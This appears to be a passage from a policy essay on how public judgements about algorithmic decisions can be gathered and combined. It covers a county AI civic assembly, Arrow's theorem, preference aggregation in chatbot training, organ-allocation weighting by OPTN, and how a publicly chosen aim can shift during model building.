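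KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a local radio report, describes the three weekends. Participants first questioned experts, including law and IT professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They also reviewed a list of tools the county already used, such as licence-plate cameras and a program that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. During the second weekend they acted out scenes, wrote proposals on the walls and commented on each other's ideas with sticky notes. In between, they talked in pairs, in small groups and as a whole assembly. On the last weekend they edited the wording and voted anonymously on their phones. Everyone could see the running count, which may have influenced late voters.

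A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, failed with 79%, one vote short if all 29 people voted.

The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. Others that passed would require the county to:

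- tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system, and disclose when staff use AI to answer emails
- leave final decisions to humans
- have an employee verify any algorithmic result that harms a resident, and offer an appeal
- audit systems for accuracy, reliability, efficiency and transparency, with riskier systems on a different schedule
- give residents legal recourse if their data leak
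- create an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

*Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, a summary that the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie wrote with the help of AI, also mentions pilot projects and staff training.

These recommendations all concern whether and how the county uses AI. None specifies a target variable or how bad one kind of error is compared with another. The recommendation on audits comes closest, since audits affect how the county judges success, but it lists four qualities without ranking them. This is partly because the county asked residents about the use of AI in county services, and much of the list they saw was products from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The county does not control how those products are trained.

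Participants did discuss one number. A group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others preferred 5%. Wanting a limit is reasonable, but a single error rate counts a needless check and a missed claim as equally bad. At the benefits agency, a 15% limit would have the same effect as the imaginary contract that required 85% accuracy, and a 5% limit would rule out both thresholds. An expert could have quickly pointed this out by asking which errors people had in mind, and participants may have been close to asking that themselves. Al Hleileh, who spoke to them about AI, recalled that they wanted to know whether systems could be "wrong specifically, not just wrong in the aggregate." Hleileh runs Civic Marketplace, which supported the article that quotes him, so his praise for the assembly warrants some caution.

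A fair assessment of the participants must compare them with the people who would otherwise decide. Jared Mead, a council member who supported the assembly, said that its members "probably know more about AI than any of the county council members" who would vote on their proposals. He added that most elected officials, including himself, had little idea how government was using AI (Sanford 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). His remarks make it harder to justify excluding residents for lack of knowledge while leaving the choice to the council, though they do not show that residents would choose a good threshold.

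An assembly suits a choice that affects everyone and can wait a few months, such as whether to score claimants at all or how many needless checks to accept. A guide from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) recommends a specific question that involves trade-offs and compromise. Snohomish's question was much broader, and people can support disclosure, audits and appeals without giving up much, at least until somebody has to pay for them. Members would face a harder choice if they had to use the table to weigh needless checks against missed claims.

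Assemblies are expensive for a single decision. Stipends for 29 people came to $14,500, before the cost of the letters, childcare and eight facilitators, and the assembly relied on donations from five foundations. A small agency could hardly afford this for every model it buys. Assemblies also leave out people who ignore the letter or can't give up three weekends. Participants who match the county's demographics may still not match its opinions, since people with strong views about AI may be more likely to reply. A random draw from all residents may also include few people who have ever had a benefit check.

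### Workshops with people who know the system

People who have been through a check know things that officials and most residents don't. Cheng and colleagues mention a plan for school start times in Boston that was meant to improve racial equity and suit pupils' sleep patterns. Its designers had not accounted for families with children at several schools, and the burden would have been worse for poorer parents with inflexible jobs. A few of those parents could have quickly explained the problem to the designers.

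The interviews about child welfare are a good model for a workshop at the benefits agency. The organisers would recruit people the agency had recently checked, some with wrong claims and some without, and claimants it had never checked. Participants would start with pairs of invented claims that differ in one respect, such as whether the claimant shares a flat, and discuss whether the agency should treat them differently. They would see the model's scores only after giving their reasons. They could then look for pairs that the model treated unfairly, and finish with the counts for whole groups. Starting with cases should stop the model's scores from influencing people's first judgements. The cases need to be short, because participants in the child-welfare study became overloaded when cases differed in many ways at once.

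Workshops like this suit choices that depend on experience: which facts about a person the model may use, whether the target variable captures a real mistake, and how much harm a check does. Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, propose involving affected people from the start, when those people can still conclude that nobody should build the system. Their process continues through design, training and monitoring, but they left testing it in practice to later case studies.

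The direct costs are modest. Cheng and colleagues gave each participant a $30 gift card, $360 in all, though they then had to transcribe more than 20 hours of recordings. The main weakness is who takes part. The researchers recruited parents through their own social media accounts and parent groups, and families under investigation might be much less willing to talk. Claimants may likewise fear that criticising the agency will attract its attention, so somebody independent should recruit them and keep their names from the agency. A workshop also leaves out taxpayers and other residents. Claimants can show officials that a needless check is worse than they had assumed, but a dozen claimants have no authority to set the threshold for everyone.

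### Written comment

In an open consultation, the agency would publish a draft with the four options, its preferred threshold and the reasons for it. Anyone could comment before a deadline. Staff would group the comments by subject, reply to each substantial point and publish the final decision with any changes.

Public comment is a good way to find mistakes. A statistician might notice that the agency's counts came from an unrepresentative set of past checks, or an advice worker might explain that one badly worded question on the form causes many of the wrong claims. One well-informed comment can be enough to reveal a mistake, so it matters little that the commenters are unrepresentative. This becomes a serious problem if the agency counts comments for and against a threshold, because an organised group can easily send more than everyone else.

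The agency pays mainly for staff time, and members of the public are unpaid. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator in Snohomish who used to collect planning comments for a nearby city, told KNKX that traditional consultation often attracts too many older, retired homeowners and misses younger working families. Claimants who already struggle with the agency's forms are unlikely to write to it about risk scores. Consultation therefore works better as a supplement to the other two settings than as a substitute for them, and it could be especially useful for checking the material an assembly will read.

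### Who writes the briefing

The way somebody presents the same facts can change which option looks better. Checking 100 people looks better if the agency reports the share of checks that find something, while checking 300 looks better if it reports the number of wrong claims missed. The agency could also say that a person with a correct claim has about a 5% chance of being checked if it checks 100 people and a 21% chance if it checks 300, which again favours checking fewer people. All three figures would be accurate. *Effort-aware Fairness* warns that judging fairness between groups makes people more sensitive to details that should be irrelevant, such as how a chart displays the data.

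Researchers who survey non-experts also have to choose what to tell them. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), a survey about models that work better for one group than for another, told participants how accurate the model was for each group. It left out base rates because, to interpret them, people would need to understand how an uneven mix of outcomes affects the accuracy a model can achieve. This simplified the task but removed a fact that some people might have thought important. The survey also randomized the order of the questions for each participant, a precaution that an agency could easily copy.

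Organisers have even more influence when they decide what a meeting is about. In Snohomish, some participants wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres, but facilitators steered them back to the county's question. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, said they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls. Jessica Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to put these in an appendix.

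Some of the evidence was also one-sided. In one acted scene, a caller reported a heart attack to an AI operator that underestimated how serious it was. The county's actual tool assists the human operators who answer the calls. Such scenes help people imagine a harm they would miss in a percentage, but neither of the two scenes that KNKX describes shows AI helping anybody. No county employees spoke either, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several participants questioned this decision, and it seems to have been a mistake. Staff may have an interest in keeping their tools, but they know what the tools do, and participants could have questioned them alongside a critic.

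The benefits agency could reduce these problems by having a claimants' group and its own fraud team write the briefing together, with separate statements wherever they disagree. It could also publish the draft for comment, let participants call their own witnesses and give the counts in more than one form. If many participants change their minds when "95 wrong claims missed" becomes "60 wrong claims found", the organisers should tell them that the wording affected their answers and let them discuss it before voting. The briefing would still not be neutral, because somebody has to choose the options.

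### Evidence that would settle the question

An experiment could test Kasy's claim and the sceptics' doubts. Researchers would put the agency's question to several hundred claimants, other residents, caseworkers and data scientists, and randomly vary whether they saw counts, percentages or a named fairness measure. If people are judging the consequences, their answers should change with the numbers. For example, they should be less willing to lower the threshold if finding 60 more wrong claims took 600 needless checks instead of 140. Their answers should also stay roughly the same when the researchers reword the options or ask again a month later.

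If lay people ignored the numbers and changed their answers with the wording much more than caseworkers and data scientists did, there would be a good case for asking lay people only about broader aims. If people who failed a quiz on false negative rates still gave answers that followed the counts and stayed steady across wordings, the low scores in the existing studies would matter much less. The experts might also be just as easily swayed, which would be a reason to distrust everyone's first answer rather than to prefer the experts' answers.

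Assemblies need a different test, because discussion may correct people's mistakes or spread them. Researchers could have several assemblies consider the same threshold at the same time, each briefed by a different team, and see whether they reach similar answers. Snohomish County held only one assembly. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* says that another organisation, FIDE North America, will evaluate the process. Interviews and observation may show what participants learned, but without a second assembly they can't show how far the speakers and facilitators shaped the 35 recommendations.

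## Whether many judgements can be combined into one objective

The members of an assembly may all understand the benefits agency's options and still disagree. But the agency can apply only one threshold, and a training program can lower only one average loss. Somebody therefore has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one ranking, set of weights or objective.

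Combining judgements is fairly easy when people disagree about a single number. Suppose five members think a missed wrong claim is 1, 2, 3, 15 and 30 times as bad as a needless check. Using the median answer, 3, the agency would check the 300 people at highest risk, and that option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. The mean, 10.2, leads to the same option, but the fifth member could raise it to 24.2 by claiming a ratio of 100, and the agency would then check everybody. The median would still be 3. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median option wins such votes whenever the options lie along a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite.

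### A majority that goes round in circles

Combining judgements becomes difficult when people care about more than one thing. Suppose three people consider three of the agency's options: checking the 300 claimants with the highest scores, checking only the top 100, or checking 100 at random.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer | 300 by score | 100 by score | 100 at random |
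| Claimant | 100 by score | 100 at random | 300 by score |
| Caseworker | 100 at random | 300 by score | 100 by score |

The taxpayer wants to find as many wrong claims as possible, and the claimant wants as few needless checks as possible. The caseworker dislikes risk scores, but thinks an agency that uses them should at least find many errors. All three rankings are sensible. But two of the three people prefer checking 300 claims by score to checking 100 by score, two prefer checking 100 by score to checking 100 at random, and two prefer checking 100 at random to checking 300 by score, so whichever option the agency chooses, a majority would prefer one of the others.

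The chair of the meeting can exploit this by choosing the order of the votes. If the group first votes between the two scoring options and then between the winner and random checks, random checks win. If it first votes between 100 by score and random checks, the final winner is 300 by score.

### Arrow's theorem

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options and two or more people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

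- It produces a consistent ranking, without cycles, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting on each pair of options fails the first condition. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, always produces a ranking but fails the third condition.

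The theorem allows good rules for narrower disagreements, such as the median for a single ratio, and it doesn't establish how often cycles occur. It therefore doesn't show that there is no public will or that every voting rule is as bad as any other, though people sometimes read it that way. It also covers only rankings, so a rule that uses the strength of people's preferences can avoid the impossibility. But then somebody has to assume that "much more important" means the same to everyone who says it. Kasy's welfare weights need a similar comparison between people.

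An agency therefore has to decide which condition to give up. If its statisticians decide by using whichever method came with their software, they make another value judgement on the public's behalf.

### Training on other people's preferences

The developers of chatbots combine judgements on a much larger scale. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a "reward model" to give each answer a score r. The usual formula is

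P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so the further A's score is above B's, the likelier people are to choose A. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The formula has one score for each answer, whoever is judging. If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the model learns the same scores as it would if everyone were slightly inclined towards A.

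*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should draw on voting theory when they decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. Developers use an aggregation rule even if they never consciously chose one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) found that the standard method of learning from human preferences in effect applies the Borda count when people disagree for reasons the model can't see.

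Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. B gets 140 Borda points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Nobody ranks C first, yet including it changes the winner, so whoever picks the answers for comparison has some control over the result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove a related result in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, that adding near-copies of an answer can substantially change what the standard method learns. They propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others.

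Comparisons also lose information about how much people care. If 60 people would gain 1 unit of welfare from A and 40 would gain 10 units from B, A wins the vote, although its average gain is 0.6 and B's is 4. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by dividing the best achievable average welfare by what a training method achieves in the worst case. Their results depend on a number β, which is high when even a slight preference makes someone's choice nearly certain. When β is low, people who care little choose almost at random, which reveals something about how strong their preferences are. The best possible method has a worst-case ratio of about β/2, while the ratio for standard methods is at least about β. Developers usually also require the chatbot to stay close to an earlier version of itself, and the ratio can then grow exponentially with β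 or have no limit, depending on which pairs people compared.

These worst cases show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't necessarily help, though a particular chatbot may still serve a divided public well.

### A kidney proposal with a single aim

The people who set the rules for organ allocation in the United States have dealt with these problems in public for longer than AI developers have. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), under federal supervision, writes the rules that rank patients for each organ from a deceased donor. Statistical models fitted to past patients' records predict how long someone will live with or without a transplant. Committees of doctors, patients and others then debate how much those predictions should count.

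David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) recounts the history of the rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the mid-2000s, kidneys went largely to the people who had waited longest, some of whom stood to benefit much less than others further down the list. A committee proposed ranking patients mainly by "life years from transplant", the years a patient could expect to live with a new kidney minus the years they could expect without one. This objective was clear and easy to defend, because it would have produced more years of life from the same number of kidneys.

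It would also have moved kidneys from older patients to younger ones. At public meetings and in written comments, patients and doctors objected that this was unfair to people who had waited for years, and some doubted that the predictions were accurate enough to decide who got a kidney. Patients also pointed out the perverse incentive described earlier, that people who looked after their kidneys would do worse. The committee dropped the plan. A later version would have matched most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but federal civil-rights officials warned that it would break age-discrimination law.

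The rules that took effect in 2014 were a compromise. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of adult patients with the longest predicted survival, and waiting time still matters a lot for the rest. Robinson values the open meetings, the published simulations and the later audits, but the process took about ten years, and few patients could follow it for that long. The debate showed that too many people rejected the proposed objective, and the committee then negotiated a rule that more of them could accept, so the process did not really combine everyone's judgements into one objective.

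### From comparisons to weights

For lungs, OPTN tried to combine people's judgements more directly. The old rules sorted patients into 36 classes, so that someone 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a much less sick patient at 249. A new system, "continuous distribution", gives each patient a single score instead:

score = Σ w_k × s_k

Here s_k is the patient's rating from 0 to 1 on attribute k, such as medical urgency, and w_k is the weight of that attribute. Doctors and statisticians can supply most of the ratings. To help choose the weights, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, a method Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare two attributes at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and software turns these comparisons into weights.

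Suppose two groups compare three attributes: urgency, survival after the transplant, and access for groups such as children. Group one considers urgency twice as important as survival and four times as important as access, and survival twice as important as access. The ratios are 4:2:1, and dividing each number by their sum, 7, gives weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If the comparisons had contradicted each other slightly, the method would have found the weights that fitted them best. Group two has the same views with urgency and survival swapped.

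The usual way to combine two groups' weights is to take their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Urgency and survival each get √(0.571 × 0.286) = 0.404, and access stays at 0.143. Dividing each by their total, 0.951, gives 0.42, 0.42 and 0.15.

Suppose one pair of lungs becomes available. Patient P scores 0.9 on urgency and 0.3 on survival, patient Q scores 0.4 and 0.7, and both score 0 on access.

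| | Urgency | Survival | Access | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one's weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Group two's weights | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Averaged weights | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The groups disagree about who should come first, and the average favours P. It weights urgency and survival equally, so P's lead of 0.5 on urgency outweighs Q's lead of 0.4 on survival. Although the average is impartial between the two groups' weights, it must still favour either P or Q, because only one of them gets the lungs. If the groups differed in size and every participant counted equally, group two would need about two thirds of the participants for Q to come first.

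Group two could also get the result it wants by exaggerating. If its members said that survival was nine times as important as urgency, the averaged weights would favour Q. Voting has a similar weakness. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible winners, every non-dictatorial rule that picks a winner from people's rankings sometimes rewards a voter for giving a false ranking.

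### Who weighed the lungs

The lung exercise ran from August to October 2020, with 196 participants. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 44% of them were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients, a category that included relatives and donors. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. According to the minutes of the lung committee's October meeting (OPTN, 2020), many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Only 17% of the patients, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was.

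| | Old rules (estimate) | Committee, 2020 | Public exercise, 2020 | Adopted in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5% | 19% | 18% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Has donated an organ | none | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| Closeness to the donor | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

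(Alcorn's table gives the committee's weight for hard-to-match patients as 10%, but the column then adds up to only 91%. The committee's total for fairness elsewhere in the same document implies 19%.)

A weight such as the 81% for closeness means little without its rating scale. Analysts got that figure by comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, farther than lungs would normally travel. Over more realistic distances, the weight was far lower, though closeness still counted for more than any other factor.

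People's views varied with their jobs. Hospital professionals were the only group to rank urgency first. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked previous organ donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. When participants divided weight between urgency and one-year survival alone, hospital professionals gave urgency 56% and the general public gave it 36%. The old score had given it 67%, and the committee wanted about 75%.

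At the committee's next meeting, staff translated these weights into exchange rates (OPTN, 2020). The committee's answers implied that one day less of expected survival on the waiting list should count as much as 2.8 extra days after a transplant, while the public's answers implied 0.9. Under the public's weights, a child anywhere in the country would also have received lungs ahead of an otherwise similar adult at the donor's hospital. One member found the distances unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. Another reported that some patients felt they were "playing God". Staff had considered asking people to choose between detailed scenarios, but thought that method worked less well with patients. This seems a poor choice, because the exercise asked people for the formula's inputs without showing them the consequences.

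### How far the committee followed the public

Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, explain the committee's final weights. The committee changed its position most on urgency and survival, giving up its strong preference for urgency and weighting the two equally, as the public had. It also raised both to 25%. Miller and Alcorn say that the public wanted about a quarter for each, but Alcorn's table shows 18% and 19%. Simulations gave better support for 25% each, which saved the most lives of the options tested.

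Participants had compared urgency with one-year survival, and several had commented that one year was too short. Committee members said they too would have given longer survival more weight. The committee also responded to these comments by using predicted five-year survival in the final score. It makes up a quarter of the score, but nobody in the public exercise had weighed it.

The final weights for closeness and for children were near the public's. Simulations suggested that children gained little from a weight above 20%. The committee gave previous donors less than half the weight the public wanted, because they rarely need lungs and a higher weight would have taken points from something else. In an informal poll during the exercise, ten of 15 committee members had wanted to give previous donors no priority.

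The exercise therefore influenced the result but did not determine it. The committee used the public's answers to choose which options to simulate, then used the simulations to adjust the weights. This was probably better than applying the averages mechanically, given who took part and how little they could see, but it makes it hard to tell how much the public decided. If the simulations had favoured a ratio of two to one, the committee might well have kept its own view.

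### What happened to the lungs

The new score took effect in March 2023. In its first year, transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list, and deaths or removals because patients had become too sick fell from 24 to 17 (OPTN, 2024). OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found no change in survival six months after the transplant. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the supply of donor lungs was also growing, so the score may not account for all of the improvement.

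The simulations were right about some things. OPTN's 2021 consultation slides predicted that the median distance between donor and patient would rise from 195 to 353 nautical miles, and in the early months it rose from 193 to 344. But OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* reported that transplants for patients with blood type O fell from 308 to 276. The simulation did not screen out incompatible blood types, so it made these patients, who can accept only type O organs, look easier to match than they are. Their transplant rate rose again after OPTN changed the blood-type points. Women were less likely than men to receive lungs before and after the policy change, though the gap narrowed, according to HealthDay's *Women continue to be less likely to receive lung transplants than men*.

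The American Society of Transplantation (2021) asked how OPTN would change the weights later and whether the public would have a say. In November 2025 the board used an emergency procedure to change them. Organisations that recover organs had increasingly been skipping patients on the ranked list, and federal officials linked this to the longer distances. Twelve members of the lung committee voted to leave the weights alone while the problem seemed to be easing (OPTN, 2025, minutes). When asked for a fallback, nine chose to raise the weight on closeness from 10% to 15%. Three days later the board approved that increase by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025, meeting summary).

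Every other weight shrank by the same proportion, so urgency and survival each fell from 25% to 23.6% and children's priority fell from 20% to 18.9%. This preserved the public's and committee's compromise among those attributes, but closeness now counts for about 59% more relative to each of them. In a letter supported by 17 other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected that the change would hurt the patients who are hardest to match. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* confirms that the new weights took effect in 2026. The public comment period on them had not yet ended. They expire after 12 months unless the board adopts them permanently.

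### The stalled kidney plan

OPTN ran a similar exercise for kidneys from January to March 2022. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, counted 431 participants, more than twice as many as for lungs, but 65% were transplant hospital professionals and only 10% were patients. This time participants compared short descriptions of patients, such as someone who can no longer have dialysis and someone who lives a short drive from the donor's hospital. Comparing such descriptions is closer to a real choice than comparing "urgency" with "efficiency".

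Larkin gives the overall preference for each of the 28 possible pairs, and they form a consistent order:

1. patients who urgently need a kidney because they cannot have dialysis
2. patients who are extremely hard to match
3. children and previous living donors, with opinion split between them
4. patients likely to live long with the kidney
5. patients who have waited 10 to 15 years
6. patients whose kidneys failed after a liver transplant
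7. patients who live very near the donor

The average ratings Larkin reports contain no cycles. Larkin doesn't count votes, so some majority preferences might still have formed cycles, but this is mild evidence that Arrow's problem is less of a threat in practice than in theory.

The order of the fourth and fifth groups is more doubtful. In the debate that Robinson describes, a plan that put years of life ahead of years of waiting fared badly, yet participants in 2022 preferred the patient with the longer expected survival. Opinions may have changed in 15 years, and the questions were different. But only one participant in ten was a patient, so people who had waited a decade for a kidney could have had little influence on the average.

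The kidney weights have not come into use. In July 2025, HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, had it pause all new work on continuous distribution until it dealt with the skipping of patients (*Modernization in Action*, 2025). According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), officials were still reviewing draft remedies in January 2026, including a faster procedure for kidneys that are hard to place.

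### Models that vote

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried a way to combine people's judgements without averaging weights in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation, and a long drive to a poor neighbourhood may be fairer but harder on the volunteer.

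Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of their own views. They chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last delivery, and a program learned a model from their choices. They could also write their own rules, then pick whichever model represented them better. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings into a list for the charity's dispatcher. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and on average gave close to half the voting power to the charity's staff.

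This can produce a different result from the lung score. If groups one and two each had a model that voted on patients P and Q, the result would be a tie, while averaging their weights puts P first. If group two had 60% of the votes, Q would win the vote, but the averaged weights would still put P first. Voting also removes the incentive to claim that survival is nine times as important as urgency when you think it is twice as important, at least when there are only two candidates.

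The WeBuildAI researchers found that participants felt their models represented them, and that the method distributed food better than the human dispatchers had. But the study was small and the stakes were low, since an organisation that misses one donation can receive the next. Decisions reached by a vote among many private models are also harder to explain. A lung patient can calculate a score from the published weights, whereas an organisation passed over by WeBuildAI would learn only that most of the models ranked another one higher.

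### What averaging does to minorities

A small group has little effect on an average, even when it has the most at stake. Suppose 5% of participants are hard-to-match patients who would give difficulty of matching a weight of 60%, and everyone else would give it 10%. The geometric average of the weights is about 11%.

Organisers can correct for this by counting groups equally, as in the public column of the lung table, but the result then depends heavily on how they define the groups. Laboratory professionals made up 4% of the participants and hospital professionals 44%, so counting the groups equally gave each laboratory professional's answers about 11 times the weight of each hospital professional's. People waiting for a transplant shared a group with recipients, relatives and donors, most of whom no longer needed an organ for themselves or their family.

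Averages can also hide a serious conflict. Alcorn reports that some patients and hospital professionals gave extreme answers in both directions when weighing urgency against survival, so the average favoured neither strongly. The average would be the same if most people thought the two mattered equally, but then hardly anyone would find the result badly wrong, whereas half of a divided group may.

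Being outvoted isn't unfair in itself, and any weight that helps one patient moves another down the list. A minority can more reasonably demand a limit on how badly it does. The lung committee did something like this for children when it looked for a weight that would give them at least as much access to transplants as before. It could set similar floors for short patients, who are mostly women, or for people with blood type O. But a floor for one group can put others at a disadvantage. Simulations suggested that a weight above 10% for blood type would leave patients with types A and AB worse off than those with O and B. Hospitals can also ask a review board for extra points for a patient whose score is too low, which helps people with conditions too rare to affect an average.

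At the benefits agency, a floor might be a maximum rate of needless checks for any group of claimants. The assembly would then choose a threshold within that limit. The members would still have to agree on the limit, but they could do so before knowing which groups it would protect.

### A test of the aggregation rule

Experiments could settle much of this dispute. OPTN has records of past donors and the patients who were waiting at the time, and a public tool that re-ranks patients under different weights. Researchers could ask a few hundred people, including many who are waiting for organs, to compare attributes in the abstract and to choose between realistic pairs of patients. They could then combine the answers in several ways, such as averaging the weights, taking medians, counting groups equally and taking a vote among individual models. Finally, they could count how many organs would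 have gone to a different person.

If nearly every rule gave the lungs to the same patients, the choice of rule would matter little, and OPTN could pick the one easiest to explain. If the abstract comparisons and the realistic choices gave different results, there would be a strong case for trusting the realistic ones, since participants would have seen what they were choosing. If the rules gave the lungs to different patients in many cases, more data would not show which rule was right. People would have to debate whether to favour the option that most of them rank first, the one with the highest average score or the one that treats the worst-off group best. They should do so before anyone calculates the results, because afterwards each group will know which rule favours it.

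## Whether a publicly chosen goal survives training

Suppose a benefits agency's caseworkers can give 100 households a year intensive help with rent arrears, debts and unclaimed benefits, and 1,000 households in the district might qualify. An assembly manages to combine its members' judgements and votes almost unanimously that the places should go to "those most in need". The agency then hires a contractor to build a model that picks them. The public has chosen the aim, but it is less clear that it has chosen the households, because staff still have to turn the phrase into a target variable, train a model to predict it, tune the result and put it to use. The aim can change at each of these stages without another vote.

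### How the available data reshape the aim

Data scientists call the first stage problem formulation, the translation of a real-world problem into a prediction task. The most detailed account of how this happens in practice comes from a private company, where nobody had voted on anything. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, draw on six months that one of them spent working with a data science team at a large American e-commerce business. They follow a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car, and sells these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The meaning of "quality" then changed in four steps:

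1. Some staff thought quality depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether that particular dealer would finance that person.
2. Few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the data scientists had too little to train on.
3. Dealers cared about credit scores, so the team tried to predict those instead. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as approximate ranges, because the law barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent.
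4. The ranges from different suppliers overlapped. Market analysis and some word-of-mouth wisdom suggested that a score above 500 made approval much likelier, so a good lead became anyone above 500.

The model never worked. For people close to the cut-off it did little better than a coin toss, and the company halted the project.

Each step sensibly addressed a practical problem, but together they changed who could benefit. The first version gave almost everyone some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to finance them. In the last, someone with a score of 490 might never hear from a dealer, even one who had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas don't think the last version was simply worse, since a model trained on dealers' past decisions would also have learned their prejudices. But the staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version. By the end, one analyst attributed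 the failure to the difficulty of telling different kinds of low credit score apart, a task CarCorp had not set out to do.

One abandoned project can't show how often public aims change like this, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects. The benefits agency would face the same pressure, because it has no record of need. It knows people's incomes, which are a poor guide to their debts, and who has applied for an emergency loan. "Most in need" could easily become "most likely to apply for an emergency loan within six months". That would leave out people who have never heard of the loans or are too ashamed to ask, and they may be the people the assembly had in mind. The health-care model that used cost to represent illness had the same flaw, but the agency could defend its model by citing a public vote.

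A shortage of data is partly due to the cost of collecting it. CarCorp's data scientists advised the company to start collecting data on dealers' decisions, but the discussion turned to what it could do with existing data. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a better response. Researchers used an algorithm to label many more outcomes after prisoners' release, instead of relying on proxies or old data. This made the predictions more accurate, reduced the differences in error rates and brought the scores closer to experts' judgements. The agency could likewise pay caseworkers to visit a few hundred households and record how badly off they are. If it decides that this costs too much, it is also deciding how closely to follow the vote.

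### Equally accurate models that pick different households

Even if the assembly hears about the emergency loans and accepts them as the target, the contractor can still produce many models that predict loan applications equally well. The models can differ in type, in the facts they use or in the random numbers with which training starts. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and they call the collection of good models the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

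Say that 100 of the 1,000 households will in fact apply for a loan. Models A and B each pick 100 households.

| | Households | Will apply for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 70 | 45 |
| On A's list only | 30 | 15 |
| On B's list only | 30 | 15 |
| On neither list | 870 | 25 |

Both models find 60 of the 100 applicants, pick 40 other households by mistake and are right about 92% of households. No report of their accuracy would distinguish them, but whether 60 households get a place depends on which model the contractor keeps. If the 30 households only on A's list are mostly large families and the 30 only on B's list are mostly pensioners living alone, choosing a model means choosing which group to help. The contractor might make that choice by keeping whichever model finished training first.

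There is a limit to how far two such models can disagree. When they give different yes-or-no answers about a household, exactly one of them is wrong. A and B each make 80 mistakes, so they can disagree about at most 160 households. In general, for two models with the same error rate e,

share of cases on which they disagree ≤ 2e

In the worst case, A and B would have only 20 households in common instead of 70.

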